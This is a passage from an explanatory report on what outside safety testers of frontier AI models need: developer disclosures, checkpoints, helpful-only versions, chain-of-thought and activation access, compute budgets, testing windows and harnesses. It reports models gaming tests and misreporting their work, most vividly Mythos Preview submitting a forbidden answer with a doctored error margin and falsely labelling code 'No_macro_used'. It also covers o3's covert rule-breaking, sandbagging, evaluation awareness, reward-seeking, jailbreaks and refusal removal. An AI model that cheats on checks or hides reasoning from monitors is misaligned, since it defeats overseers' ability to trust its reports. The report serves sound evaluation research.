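| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or make the tests misleading | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities, and put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not far better than earlier ones at sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) or at sabotaging research | Its capabilities fitted the growth in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think its reasoning harder to monitor |
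| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers had seen | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

METR's conclusions were tentative. It thought the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, or to be capable of rogue replication, which means copying itself and surviving outside human control. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly about its abilities or sabotage AI development. Finally, it thought a slightly more capable model would probably be safe in the same ways.

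The conclusions about research speed and replication depend on the model being roughly as weak as it looked. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 15 minutes (the range was 65 minutes to 4½ hours). That estimate would be a poor guide to the model's abilities if OpenAI had suppressed some of them, or had a tool that brought out much more ability.

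The conclusion about misleading researchers depends more on the answer about hidden reasoning. An automated monitor read the reasoning from 789 test runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, but a model that had learned to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning might have produced the same result. METR's own reading found cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested, and even changed its approach to suit the type of test. METR relied partly on the model's abilities having grown at the expected rate for its margin of safety, and OpenAI's answer about training compute supported this.

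According to the card, the background information gave METR "much higher confidence" in its conclusions than it had in earlier tests of this kind. METR's staff can't have become much more skilled in the three weeks. A short set of answers let the same people draw firmer conclusions from the same runs, as we would expect if they had lacked information. But higher confidence doesn't mean greater accuracy, and neither METR nor OpenAI reported that the answers changed any conclusion.

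### How far a developer's word goes

Neither the system card nor METR's progress report describes any check of OpenAI's answers against its training records. The wording of those answers also leaves room for error. OpenAI denied "direct" pressure on the reasoning, so indirect pressure remained possible, and it said it knew of no contrary evidence, which is weaker than saying there was none. The public can't examine the exact wording because METR removed it from the published report. Lucas Sato of METR says none of the deletions affected its conclusions. The practice continued in June 2026, when METR received updated answers for GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that let OpenAI review its post before publication (METR, 2026).

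How much a tester can learn from a developer's unchecked answer depends on how often the developer would give that answer when it was false. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 90% chance that a model doesn't sandbag, a 5% chance that it sandbags and reveals this in its reasoning, and a 5% chance that it sandbags but was trained not to reveal it. Hundreds of runs with no sign of sandbagging practically rule out the second possibility, but the third stays at about 5% however many more runs she does.

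She then asks whether training put pressure on the reasoning, and the developer says no. If a developer that had applied such pressure would wrongly deny it one time in five, the chance of silent sandbagging falls to about 1%. At four times in five, the chance is still about 4%, so she has learned almost nothing. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true rate of false assurances. A tester can lower that rate by checking some answers, since a developer that expects checks will be more careful.

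A developer can also give a false answer in good faith, for example if it made Google's mistake without noticing. Large training runs use many tasks and grading programs, and the person who fills in a questionnaire may not know what each program had access to. Similarly, OpenAI first suspected contamination when its own model solved problems it shouldn't have been able to solve. Developers have the records, but someone still has to search them for the right thing.

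Outsiders sometimes notice a problem, or at least its symptoms, first. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist and others had asked developers to report such changes. Outsiders can also measure how well a model controls what it writes in its reasoning when told to. Cheng says that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not yet exist. A tester who sees a high score should trust a clean chain of thought less, but the score doesn't show whether the developer penalised the reasoning or whether the model actually hides anything.

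Some of a developer's answers are easy to check. If a developer says that none of the test questions were in its training data, a tester can try to make the model recite them, as OpenAI did with its rivals' models, and one exact recital would show that the answer was wrong. Claims about rewards are harder to check, because a tester would need to see the grading programs and what those programs had access to. The tester could ask for a random sample of training tasks, with the model's scores and written reasoning, and look for attempts where the model lost marks for admitting something. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a broader investigation, in which METR would study a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. METR would need access to the developer's records as well as answers to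 questions about them.

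## Access to checkpoints, helpful-only versions and internals

A tester can use training records to choose which experiments to run, but she may need a non-public version of the model to run them. A developer's staff can do four things that an outsider with a public account usually can't: question a helpful-only version that doesn't refuse requests, compare checkpoints from different points in training, read the model's full chain of thought, and measure its internal activity as it works.

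### Names for different kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access. When it was published, developers gave outside auditors little more than black-box access, as far as the public knew. The paper compares black-box testing to judging software without reading or changing its code. Nobody can try every possible input, so black-box auditors must guess which ones will cause trouble. They also can't study a model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

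White-box auditors can also see and change the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. An attack program can then use the gradients to work out which change to a prompt would bring the model closer to a harmful answer, while a black-box attacker has to use trial and error. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access, but the technical argument draws mostly on other people's published experiments.

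The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI later asked developers to give outside testers "appropriate" access but did not specify what that meant. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access and matched each to a standard in the code.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | Matching standard |
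|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Question it before release, including its checkpoints and a helpful-only version; read the raw chain of thought; switch filters on and off | Best practice |
| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tune it, control how it picks each word, and see the probabilities of words and the filters' verdicts | State of the art |
| AL3, white-box | Also see and change activations, use gradients, and examine the filters directly | More innovative |

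The higher levels also come with more information about the model. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell from public documents, no outside tester had yet been given white-box access to a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer does not release. They add that developers may grant more access than they disclose.

In this scheme, a developer could use "black-box" to describe access to a helpful-only version with the full chain of thought, or to the ordinary product a week before release. Researchers also disagree about the other names. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as something grey-box auditors can't do, while Charnock and colleagues include it in grey-box access. Readers of an outside test report therefore need a list of what the testers could do.

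### What a refusal hides

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about dangerous biology. It refuses 60 and gets 30 of the other 40 right. Its score is 30%, but it might know all or none of the answers to the questions it refused, so it could know anywhere from 30% to 90% of the answers. Its 75% score on the questions it answered is a poor estimate for the rest, because it probably refused the most dangerous ones. A helpful-only version would give the tester a score on all 100.

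A skilled tester can get past some refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. But even after 50 jailbreaks fail, another may work, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks. Access to the helpful-only version would make most of this work unnecessary.

An outside tester needs the release version, rather than the helpful-only one, to measure how much help a criminal could get from the released product. Ideally, she can also turn off its filters to see whether the model or a filter blocked an answer.

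Insiders also use helpful-only models to help test other models. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet act out the hidden behaviours, and used the transcripts to train some of their models. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.6 as one of two automated investigators in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. An ordinary model might refuse to write the manipulative or criminal requests needed for such an investigation. Outsiders can use an open-weight model instead, though it may be less capable.

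Developers have a good reason to be careful with these versions. As Charnock and colleagues point out, a malicious tester could use one to plan a cyberattack.

### Reading the reasoning and the activations

Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' chains of thought, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In one case Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview had instructions not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted that number as its own result and widened the margin of error, writing in its reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

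A tester who saw only the final answer would have found a correct number with a sensible margin of error. The raw chain of thought exposed the cheating immediately. An ingenious tester might have caught it without the chain of thought, for example by planting a wrong number in the forbidden records and checking whether the model repeated it, but she would have had to think of that beforehand.

In another case, the chain of thought revealed less. Mythos Preview used macros in a task that prohibited them, and set a variable called `No_macro_used` to true at the top of its code. Nothing it wrote mentioned a grader, but a tool that translates activations into words produced phrases about fooling one. A careful reader of the code could have spotted the false label, so the activations mainly added evidence about why it was there. That evidence is incomplete because Anthropic didn't test whether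 the internal signs of a grader affected the model's behavior.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how this tool works. It consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under test. One turns a list of activations, h, into a short text. The other sees only the text and tries to rebuild the list, giving ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, and the researchers measure their success as

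1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average list of activations. The score is 0 if the text is no more use than guessing the average every time, and 1 if the rebuilt list is perfect. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't require the text to be true, and it often contains invented details. For example, when the tool was given a passage about Korean historical records, its output mentioned a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. The researchers found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring words. A tester therefore needs practice to read the output well. She can practise on open-weight models, for which the researchers have published finished tools. But however skilled she is, she can't get such a tool for a closed model unless the developer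 shares the weights or builds it for her.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, is probably the strongest reason to give outside testers deeper access. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is, and running the same test more often won't correct the error.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports an experiment from a joint project with OpenAI. The researchers measured how often OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, before and after they edited its chain of thought. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts.

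The starting rates differ, presumably because the researchers removed the thoughts from runs that had them and inserted them into runs that didn't. If so, o3 misbehaved about 24% of the time without these thoughts, whether they had been removed or had never been there. Inserting them closed only about half the gap between the two sets of runs (5.9 of 11.3 percentage points), perhaps because the inserted sentences fitted the rest of the reasoning less well.

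A tester who could read o3's reasoning but not edit it might have noticed that the model behaved better in runs where it mentioned a test. She couldn't have told whether thinking about a test caused the better behavior, because scenarios that look artificial might also be less tempting, and the model would then have behaved well in them anyway. A tester who can edit the reasoning can check this by keeping the scenario the same and changing only what the model says about being tested.

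To do this, a tester has to stop the model partway, edit what it has written so far, and let it continue from the new text. Public interfaces normally let users write their own side of a conversation but not the model's reasoning, so Apollo Research says the experiment is impossible with standard black-box access. But the tester doesn't need to see activations or weights. Sheshadri and colleagues classify a similar technique, dictating the opening words of a model's answer, as black-box. A developer could probably let trusted testers edit the model's reasoning without revealing much about how the model is built.

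Editing won't remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested if the model never wrote that suspicion down. Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicions in Mythos Preview by having an automated investigator test the model in invented scenarios. Anthropic discarded transcripts whose scenario mentioned testing, and applied the activation tool just before each of the model's replies. Another model judged whether the tool's text output referred to an evaluation.

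| Signs of evaluation awareness | Share of the model's turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the written text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Someone reading only the text would have found awareness of being tested in 1.1% of turns and missed it in another 6.5%. The activation tool flagged only about a quarter of the turns in which the model openly wrote about a test, possibly because Anthropic applied it at a single point before each reply. The true rate of unwritten awareness may therefore be higher than 6.5%.

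False alarms don't seem to explain the result. In records of Anthropic staff programming with the model, the tool found signs of awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns. Anthropic warns that false alarms could be more common in higher-stakes real situations, which would look more like its tests.

Anthropic then checked whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour. It recorded activations for prompts in which an agent recognises a test and for similar prompts in which it doesn't, and took the difference as a direction that represents awareness of testing. It found two related directions in the same way, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when watched. Suppressing these directions made an early version of Mythos Preview misbehave moderately more, mostly by helping people misuse it. Deception barely changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.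 Even with awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did normally.

Apollo Research argues that testers must now assume that awareness of being tested is always present and materially affects every black-box result. This goes too far for Mythos Preview, because most turns showed no sign of awareness and suppressing it changed fairly little. But Anthropic needed access to the model's activations to learn that the effect was modest. An outside tester who had only the same good test scores couldn't have ruled out an effect as large as the one in o3, where covert actions nearly doubled.

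Skilled testers can also make their tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test software that produces records of a model's actions, and none of the tested models could reliably tell these from records of real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a chatty message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. Signs in the activations of awareness of being tested fell or stayed level on all eleven tests, though some of the falls were small enough to be chance.

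An outsider could do this rewriting without special access. Checking whether it worked is harder. She could ask the model whether a transcript came from a test, but a deceptive model might lie, and even an honest one might work out the answer only because she asked.

### What a series of checkpoints can show

Outsiders sometimes get unreleased checkpoints, but usually for a short time and near the end of development. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects examples from developers' system cards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute got an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch in September 2025. These checkpoints show roughly what the developer is about to release. A tester needs several checkpoints from the same training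 run to find out when a behaviour appeared and what might have caused it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies reward-seeking using checkpoints from a single o3 run. A reward-seeking model does what it expects the grader, the program that scores it, to reward. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developer's wishes.

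The researchers therefore gave the grader and the developer conflicting preferences. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these preferences. The researchers used fine-tuning because models often treat such claims as suspect when they appear in a prompt. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

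The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in behaviour between the two copies:

gap = rate(G wants f, D wants not-f) − rate(G wants not-f, D wants f)

Here G is the grader, D is the developer, f is a behaviour such as finishing the task no matter what, and the rate is how often the model does f. A positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than the developer. The documents have to mention both because, if they described only the grader's taste, the model might follow it as a guide to what its users want.

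In one test, the model promises a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of about 300 runs in which each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
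| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For its main coding tests, the paper compares odds instead of percentages, because a rate near 0% or 100% can't move much further. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one.

These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents may also have had side effects. Both early copies broke fewer promises than the checkpoint did before fine-tuning, probably because so many of the documents discussed honesty. Two checkpoints also can't establish a steady trend. Better evidence for one comes from 14 coding tests, where the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The models' preferences changed comparatively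 little when the documents put users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law in conflict.

A tester with only the finished model could have filled in at most one row of the table. She couldn't have used an older model for the other row, because two models differ in much more than how long they trained. Reading the reasoning wouldn't have been enough either. On a separate set of tests, the early and late checkpoints mentioned the grader in nearly the same share of runs (30–32%), but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

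Six of the eight authors worked at Apollo Research and two at OpenAI. They also tried the method on open-weight models, which anybody can download. One was a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its gap on one aspect of coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Outsiders could have developed and checked much of the method on models like these, but only OpenAI could supply the o3 checkpoints. This is fairly good evidence that the outsiders had the skill but lacked access to the checkpoints, though we can't tell from the study how much they relied on the expertise of their two OpenAI co-authors.

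### When access to internals doesn't help

AuditBench is the best evidence that deeper access doesn't always produce better tests. Its investigating agent did best with prompt-writing software that didn't use the models' internals. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent five tools that did. The effect of these tools depended on how the target model had learned its hidden behaviour and how thoroughly the researchers had trained it not to confess.

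| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of the five tools, compared with ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | 6.7 points better |
| From example conversations | Weaker | About the same |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| From example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

The prompt-writing software also helped little with the hardest models (last row), where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

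The agent often used the tools badly. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool that labels patterns in the model's activations pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This gave the agent the evidence it needed, but it lacked the skill to follow it up. It asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

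The comparison also put the tools that used internals at a disadvantage. Three of the five could only return results from the same 50 general prompts, so the agent couldn't apply them to a conversation of its choice. But it could give the prompt-writing software a hint and get up to 100 new prompts at a time. The difference matters for behaviours that appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everybody else normally. None of the tools that used internals helped the agent discover this. Software that made the model write the user's messages led the agent to the answer in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This worked because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

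When 50 general prompts were enough to reveal how a model behaved, examining its internals could work almost as well. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered in only 1 of 16 runs that another model was sceptical of AI regulation. It succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in words, and in 15 with the best prompt-writing software.

The most successful tools also need more access than a public account usually gives. They have the model continue raw text outside a conversation, write the user's messages, or begin its answer with words the tester supplies. Sheshadri and colleagues class all of these as black-box, but say that only the ordinary chat set-up resembles what most public interfaces offer. Their results suggest that developers could help outside testers a good deal by offering a few extra functions, without giving access to the model's internals.

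A later experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more benefit from access to a model's internals. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about supposed flaws in the programs that score models during training, and had learned to exploit them secretly. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the programs supposedly gave higher scores for it. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved this way. It had only a chat function and the tool that turns activations into text, which this time it could apply to any reply. The agent sometimes found the underlying cause without seeing any training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The researchers adjusted the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which may have favoured the new tool, though they checked the rules against their own grading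 of 22 reports.

The tool helped agents explain the odd behaviours but didn't help them find many more. It also made no difference for agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training. They typically searched for "reward model" and found the documents describing the flaws almost immediately, so in this case training data was a good substitute for access to internals.

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can generally replace another. They argue that a black-box tester might struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, even with the whole dataset. The Haiku model was an unusually easy case for a search because, unlike most real faults, the flaws it had learned to exploit were explained in its training documents.

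## Compute, testing time and internal tools

A tester with the right version of a model still needs computing power, time and software to find out what it can do. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen data, takes a lot of all three. It can show what the model could do if somebody worked to make it better at a dangerous task, whereas ordinary tests measure the model as its developer built it. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and retrain them.

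### What fine-tuning takes

To fine-tune a model, a tester needs permission, data, hardware and a training method that works. Anybody with money can rent AI chips by the hour, but only the developer of a closed model can let outsiders retrain it. Charnock and colleagues place this kind of fine-tuning access in the middle of their three levels of access. Outsiders can fine-tune open-weight models without asking the developer.

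Outside testers with enough money could hire experts to produce some of the data they lack, but they would also need to know what to ask for and what to reject. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had biologists with PhDs write out laboratory procedures that they had carried out themselves and that nobody could find online. It received more than 100 and kept 52 after checking them.

The difficulty of the training depends on its aim. Researchers have repeatedly removed the refusals of open-weight models by training them on examples, and "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's models are available online. Making a model better at a hard subject is more difficult and usually takes reinforcement learning, in which software has the model attempt a task many times, lets it use tools, and rewards successful attempts. OpenAI has its own software for this, which outsiders can't rent.

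### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data, and has good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for chips, but can't build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

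They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model answered general science questions about as well as before. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

The biology version improved a lot. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests, by a single point, and did worse on the rest. On SecureBio's four tests, it scored about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

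OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss also stayed below High in biology and hacking, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's "field-leading training stack".

The hacking version hardly improved. Its gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general mistakes, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at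 each professional exercise to solve 75% of them.

OpenAI attributes most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. A developer could give outsiders a helpful-only version connected to a browser without letting them fine-tune anything. They might then have learned most of what OpenAI learned, at a small fraction of the cost. But nobody could have known this without doing the training, and it may not be true of other models. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, which probably left less to gain. It also used simple tools and a fairly small set of specialist data, so a better-prepared attacker might get further.

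Outsiders can now repeat the experiment without permission, and Redwood Research has retrained gpt-oss for its own purposes. But outsiders could only start after the release, when OpenAI could no longer recall the weights.

OpenAI compared a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with Chinese open-weight models that it had not fine-tuned, because it lacked the capacity to train them all. The comparison therefore understates what the Chinese models could do if fine-tuned, and probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. An outside group with enough money could fine-tune the Chinese models and redo the comparison without anyone's permission.

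### Letting a model work for longer

A tester can also bring out more ability without changing the model by giving it more run-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while it works on a task. Testers usually measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so a long task can use many millions of tokens.

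McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured how much the compute budget matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran five sets of tasks on six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also included AISI's earlier results on two sets of hacking tasks, bringing the total to 12 models.

The method was deliberately simple. Each run had a budget of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the tasks. When the record of a run grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. In half of the runs on the five main sets, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. An attacker often has such feedback when writing code, which either works or doesn't, but seldom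 when asking an open-ended question.

| Tasks | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath: hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench: work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro: changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
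| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied between models by about as much as the gains themselves, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Gains on the two software sets were small partly because testers already give models large budgets for them, and partly because some of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, so a larger budget can't help. The gain on HealthBench was also small. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, perhaps because the questions depend on knowledge that a model either has or lacks.

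To find out whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from one doubling by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3, gives the expected gain from a tenfold increase. A score counted as still rising if this expected gain was at least 1 percentage point. That threshold is low, since a gain of about 0.3 points over the last doubling is enough to meet it.

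By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving on a set of 71 hacking exercises at 50 million. In a simulated attack on a company network, three of the five models were still improving when the budget of 100 million tokens ran out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one. The scores of models that were still improving are only a minimum for what those models can do, because a bigger budget would have raised them.

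A fixed budget is also more misleading for newer models. On FrontierMath, scores for the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while those for later models generally kept rising as the budget grew. A tester who keeps using a budget that was enough for a 2025 model may therefore underestimate what its successor can do and how fast models are improving.

AISI gave these models much more compute than most published tests do, including many by developers. So an outsider with enough money can match or exceed common practice, at least for models it can use freely. Matching a particular developer is harder because developers often don't disclose their token budgets, though they could do so in one line. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on these tests, including developers' system cards and public leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token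 budget.

### What a thorough test costs

AISI's runs on SWE-Bench Pro are a convenient example. They covered 100 tasks, with five runs per task and up to 30 million tokens per run, for each model and feedback condition:

100 × 5 × 30 million = 15 billion tokens

If a developer lets a tester use 2 million tokens a minute, the test takes up to 7,500 minutes, or just over five days of continuous running.

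The programmer Simon Willison reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra would cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At those rates, 15 billion tokens would cost $150,000 if the model only read and $750,000 if it only wrote. Agents mostly reread, so a more realistic estimate is $210,000, which assumes nine tokens read for each one written. The same calculation gives the following costs for AISI's hacking tests.

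| Test of one model | Most tokens it could use | Time at 2 million a minute | Price at nine read to one written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 software tasks, 30 million each, five runs | 15 billion | 5.2 days | $210,000 |
| 71 hacking exercises, 50 million each, five runs | 17.75 billion | 6.2 days | $248,500 |
| One simulated network attack, 100 million, five runs | 0.5 billion | 4.2 hours | $7,000 |

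These are upper limits, and the real bill could be far smaller. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 7.9% of runs without feedback and 0.3% of runs with feedback used their whole budget, because most ended when the model solved the task or began repeating itself. Developers also commonly charge less for text that the model has recently processed, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) advertises lower costs than before. On TerminalBench, however, about a third of runs without feedback used their whole budget, and a tester can't be sure beforehand how much of the budget her task will use.

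AISI could pay $210,000 out of its annual budget without much trouble, but that would be more than the whole grant for most university researchers. METR gets its tokens free from the developers, so it is more likely to be limited by how many tokens it can use each minute.

### Days instead of weeks

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers. The connection's rate limit capped how much its users could send and receive in a given time, so they quickly ran out of capacity for large tests.

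If four testers share the 2 million tokens a minute equally, each needs almost 21 days to use the 15 billion tokens planned for a test like the one above. A tester with three days gets about 2.2 billion, or 14% of that. She could keep all 500 runs and cut each to 4.3 million tokens, but she would miss tasks that the model solves only after long work. She could run each task once with about 22 million tokens, but she couldn't tell a reliable ability from a lucky success. Or she could keep the long runs and the repeats and test only 14 tasks, which would leave a very wide margin of error.

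Only the developer can give an outside tester access to an unreleased model, raise the rate limit or start the test earlier, so a bigger budget wouldn't help the tester.

Axios relied partly on unnamed testers, but public records confirm that short testing windows are common. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, miclchen lists three working days for AISI and one week for its American counterpart, CAISI. The longest recent window in the list is METR's three weeks with GPT-5. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

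The records don't show that testing windows have shrunk steadily. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, seven days with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. But the records cover only disclosed windows, so the testers who spoke to Axios may have seen a decline that doesn't appear there.

Short testing windows cause some problems that more tokens per minute would not have solved. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release and a second one two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Testers have to design a test, run a small trial, read the results and fix mistakes before the large run, and more compute speeds up only part of this work.

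Good test material can cost more than tokens. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, several times as much as the tokens in the example above. According to Canal, one developer suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet, which would be cheaper but much riskier.

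Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, blames most of these conditions on developers giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A tester who depends on a developer's goodwill can't easily demand another week or a higher rate limit. If Chan is right, the shortages of time and capacity have little to do with developers' budgets.

### One model, two harnesses

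A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. Two testers with the same model and plenty of tokens can get very different results if their harnesses differ.

One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal, and a model loses marks if it needs more moves than people do. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, in an entry dated 17 November 2026. The model needed a special set-up to reach that score, a harness adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

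The harnesses differ mainly in what they keep for the model between moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, and summarises older material when the record gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at different reasoning-effort settings.

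| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

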